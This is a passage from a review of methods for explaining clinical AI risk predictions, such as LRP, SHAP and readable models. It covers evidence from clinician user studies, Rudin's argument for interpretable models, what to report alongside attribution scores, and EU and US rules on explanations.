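The main argument for explanations is that they give clinicians something to check, such as a measurement they can repeat. Haas and colleagues argue that explanations allow such checks and help clinicians decide when to override the model. This argument is plausible but assumes that clinicians will use explanations to look for errors. Naiseh and colleagues, whose work Rosenbacke and colleagues review, found that some clinicians skipped the explanations, misunderstood them or used them only to confirm their first impression. In a later study of 41 practitioners, explanations made recommendations more acceptable but did not help practitioners spot the wrong ones.

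The design of the display may affect clinicians' accuracy and trust. Ud Din and colleagues report that, in a study by Cabitza and colleagues, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single prediction, and their trust matched the quality of the advice more closely. Signed LRP scores also give evidence on both sides, unless the developers choose the positive-only rule or the screen lists only the strongest reasons for an alarm. A balanced list of scores may not have the same effect, since a row of small negative numbers is less striking than a written argument against the diagnosis, so this would be worth testing.

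Explanations might also teach less experienced staff, as several of the intensive-care clinicians expected, but the evidence is mixed. Gaube and colleagues found that annotated X-rays helped emergency and internal medicine doctors but not radiologists. In contrast, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with the most experience of examining moles gained most from explanations, while those who rarely examined them were more accurate with the AI's diagnosis alone. Neither result shows lasting learning, which would require testing the clinicians later without the AI.

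A third argument for explanations is contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision on specific grounds. A patient can't easily dispute a risk of 76%, but can point out that the record lists a drug they stopped taking. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* argues that clinicians need evidence they can inspect and challenge, and that evaluations should measure whether they detect failures and override them. This benefit doesn't depend on better average accuracy, so the trials above aren't evidence against it. But an explanation can also make a decision harder to challenge. One junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over a colleague's intuition.

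### False reassurance and lost time

The main risk of explanations is that they make a wrong prediction look well-founded. The random charts in Vienna show that an explanation can gain trust with very little information, and the melanoma study shows that trust can rise for uncertain predictions too. More detail doesn't necessarily help. Ud Din and colleagues report that Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. The clinicians were most accurate with the simplest version, and the extra detail made the system harder to understand without changing their trust.

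In the study by Jin and colleagues, 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of an explanation were incorrect, so most of the changes were improvements. A clinic would need to know how often explanations of its own model improve decisions, and how often they lead to worse ones, before deciding whether the explanations are worth the risk.

Explanations also take time to read. Several clinicians interviewed by Naiseh and colleagues were reluctant to use the tool because some explanations took too much effort. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of the 39 participants wanted only the few most important scores. Half of the people Rahman and colleagues interviewed asked for simple, concise explanations that they could open if they wanted to.

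A short list is quicker to read but can leave out the evidence that would make a clinician hesitate. Showing the two or three largest scores on each side would take little more space, and adding the total of the omitted scores would show how much is missing.

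## Choosing a method and stating its assumptions

Developers usually choose the model first, and that choice limits how they can explain it. A typical clinical risk score uses a few dozen variables from the patient's record. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, used 26 to predict which patients of a Boston hospital would return within 30 days. For a score of this size, the options compare as follows:

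| | LRP | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | neural networks | any | models with gradients | only itself |
| Access needed | all weights and neuron outputs | inputs and outputs; the trees themselves for the fast version | gradients | coefficients |
| Cost per patient | one forward and one backward pass | 67 million combinations of variables if exact, thousands if sampled, far less for trees | often 50 to 200 passes in each direction | a few multiplications |
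| Reference value | usually zero, set by the input coding | a chosen group of patients | a chosen patient | set by the input coding |
| Other choices | a rule for each layer, treatment of biases | how to fill in the variables not yet revealed | path and number of steps | form of the model |

### Why tabular tools usually come with SHAP

Tree ensembles, such as random forests, are often the most accurate models for this kind of data. Each tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether they had more than two admissions in the past year. A tree ensemble has no neurons or layers for LRP to pass relevance through.

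TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for these models, computes exact scores by following the branches instead of trying every combination of variables. Its running time is proportional to the number of trees, times the number of leaves per tree, times the square of the depth. Adisa's most accurate model had 300 trees with up to six questions in a row, so each tree had at most 64 leaves. The calculation therefore takes at most about 700,000 steps (300 × 64 × 36), which a computer finishes in well under a second.

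TreeSHAP also leaves the developer fewer decisions than LRP does. The main one is whether to vary each variable independently or to respect its correlations with the others. Sarpong and Commey recommend varying them independently by default, and supplementing this with the version that respects correlations when two columns are closely related by construction. They consider tabular data the best fit for SHAP, and they list LRP among their preferred methods for text, graphs and sequences but not for tables.

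People can explain a model carelessly even with a convenient tool. Adisa reports the highest accuracy for one tree ensemble but explains a different one. The paper also describes a patient who would be sent to a kidney specialist after being flagged for high creatinine, although the models' inputs included no laboratory results.

LRP's speed is an advantage when the input is long. Du and colleagues' transformer takes up to 512 events per patient, and they preferred integrated gradients to SHAP because the number of passes doesn't grow with the length of the record. LRP needs only one backward pass. For networks that analyze microscope slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, recommend LRP, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT if the developer has full access to the network, and SHAP if the inputs are features a pathologist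 already understands, such as gland counts. Even LRP can take hours on a slide with billions of pixels.

Speed hardly matters for a small network with 26 inputs, because a few thousand runs take very little time. LRP's basic rule is also no better than gradient × input for such a network. Its developer would usually do better with SHAP or integrated gradients, which make the comparison patient explicit. LRP makes more sense for recurrent networks and transformers that process whole patient histories.

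### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals, courts and lenders should use models that people can read directly, rather than choose a method for explaining black box models.

Rudin holds that complex models have little or no advantage in accuracy when the data consist of well-prepared, meaningful variables. Adisa's results roughly support this, with an AUROC of 0.696 for the best tree ensemble and 0.675 for a logistic regression. The difference is too large to be chance, but a hospital might well accept it in return for a model its staff can read. An additive model, which fits a separate curve for each variable, is also readable and might close part of the gap.

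Rudin's next premise is that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the model for every patient, it would be an equally good model, and the hospital could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten. This objection is strongest against methods such as LIME, which imitate the original model. LRP instead summarises one calculation by the network, and a summary can be correct but incomplete. The objection still partly applies to LRP, because readers can easily mistake a correct score for something else, such as the effect of removing a variable.

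High stakes matter because staff often have information that the model lacks. A nurse who knows that the patient has just climbed the stairs can ignore the points for a fast pulse in a points-based score, but a network doesn't give the pulse a fixed number of points. Rudin adds that an explained black box gives people two systems to troubleshoot instead of one. The second system, the explanation, failed in the intensive-care study whose LRP formulas lost most of the relevance.

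Rudin concludes from these premises that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

The main reply is that the network sometimes predicts much better. In Bogotá, choosing the regression would mean offering personal help to 92 fewer of every 295 patients who go on to miss an oral-health appointment. That would be a strong reply if the gain were certain, but the random split of the data may have inflated it. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well the best readable model would predict, since the regression apparently had no interactions between variables.

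Others doubt that either kind of explanation is essential. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that rated performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based cancer tests but explainability only as recommended. On this view, good trial results can justify using a tool even if nobody can explain each prediction. Medicine accepts many drugs on this basis, but few risk models have such results.

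Rudin's weaker proposal is the most useful in practice. Developers can fit the best readable model they can, test it and the network on patients from a later year, and publish both results. The readable model is the better choice if the difference is as small as Adisa's, but if it is as large as Bogotá's and holds up, the network is worth keeping, and its scores can help with checking.

### What to state next to the scores

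Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. It covers the model and the explained output, the features and any rescaling or recolouring of their scores, and the reference value. It also covers how the method treats absent features, which path or sampling it uses, its mathematical guarantees and the size of its approximation error. The remaining items are a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

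None of the checklist's ten items covers the rule for passing relevance backward, although Sarpong and Commey count it among the five choices that define attribution methods. This omission matters for LRP. Innani and colleagues do ask developers to report propagation rules, along with reference values and a faithfulness test.

Here is what a hospital could state for the ward model's patient at 88% risk, who has a fast pulse and low albumin:

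| What to state | Statement for this patient | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Explained output | Deterioration logit, which is 2; plus raises the risk | Sarpong and Commey |
| Rule in each layer | Basic rule in both layers | Innani and colleagues |
| Input coding | Three 0/1 variables; zero means normal pulse, no physiotherapy, normal albumin | Sarpong and Commey |
| Share left in biases | −4, next to scores of 4 for pulse and 2 for albumin | neither directly |
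| Faithfulness test | A normal pulse would lower the logit by 4 and normal albumin by 2, but both together by 5, not 6. Recent physiotherapy would lower it by 2, although it scores 0. | both |

The last row is the most informative because it shows where the scores match the network's behaviour and where they don't. A real test would cover many patients and measure how often the signs were right.

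Clinicians at the bedside will not read all ten items. The screen should show which output is being explained, what a plus sign means, which patient is used for comparison, and how much of the relevance goes to the network's bias terms. The rest can go in the documentation. The full statement can be short, as Sarpong and Commey show by covering all ten items for an invented credit model in one paragraph, including a warning that two of the model's variables are correlated.

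Innani and colleagues also recommend reporting one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together, and describing any disagreement. When the two methods conflict, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both explain the same output for the same features, then that they use the same reference, and then that neither has a large approximation error. Only a conflict that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

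### European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but sets tighter limits on the use of health data. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

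The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that this amounts to a right to an explanation, which some legal scholars had doubted. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the system had used. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

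Signed scores would satisfy this only partly. They show which variables counted and in which direction, but an input of zero usually gets no score even if the network used it. They also don't reliably show how different data would have changed the prediction. For the no-show patient at 73% risk, a plain sentence would come closer to the court's suggestion: "If you had booked recently, your predicted risk would have been 4.7%."

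The words "actually applied" also matter. The credit agency had given the woman information suggesting her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal. A plausible list of scores that misrepresents the network would have the same defect.

Most clinical displays probably fall outside Article 22, because a doctor or nurse makes the decision. Automated scheduling is less clear. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a clinic that double-books everyone above a set no-show score might be making automated decisions even if a clerk enters the bookings. It is uncertain whether sharing a slot affects a patient significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

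Suppliers can't refuse to explain a model just by calling it a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This matters for LRP because a hospital needs the network's weights to compute the scores.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems, but Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that it doesn't prescribe any explanation method. High-risk systems must come with enough information for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs, understand the limitations and oversee the system effectively.

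Signed scores can help with the first of these tasks if users know what the signs mean. They don't show how often the model is wrong or for which patients it works badly, so they can't satisfy the requirement alone. Clinicians in the user studies often accepted wrong advice, so a hospital would also need evidence that its staff can overrule the model when they should.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were running late.

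Article 86 of the Act gives people seriously affected by a decision a separate right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* summarizes this right as covering only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That annex includes emergency patient triage, but Article 86 doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that the right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so the delay may not apply to it.

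Under Article 86, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). LRP scores for a triage model would provide only part of this explanation because they would leave out what the nurse did with the prediction.

### US rules on software that clinicians can review

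In the United States, being able to review a recommendation can help keep software from counting as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration, explains four conditions that such software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
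- It gives health professionals recommendations without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Signed scores are relevant only to the last condition, and they can't help meet it when decisions are urgent. The FDA assumes that clinicians won't have time to review the basis for urgent advice, and it warns that people rely too much on automated advice under time pressure. Its examples of devices include sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration. The Danish early-warning system would therefore almost certainly be a device, however good its explanations were.

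LRP scores could help with slower decisions. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the last condition partly because it doesn't show clinicians which key variables influenced the recommendation, which LRP scores could do. But it also fails because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or the details of the data used to develop and test it.

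The FDA also recommends a plain-language description of the method, the results of validation studies and a warning about missing or unexpected values. A list of LRP scores contains none of these, and a missing value entered as zero may not appear on the list. In the description of a model like Yang and colleagues' breast cancer network, developers should also tell oncologists that the network learned which therapies doctors prescribed, not which ones worked.
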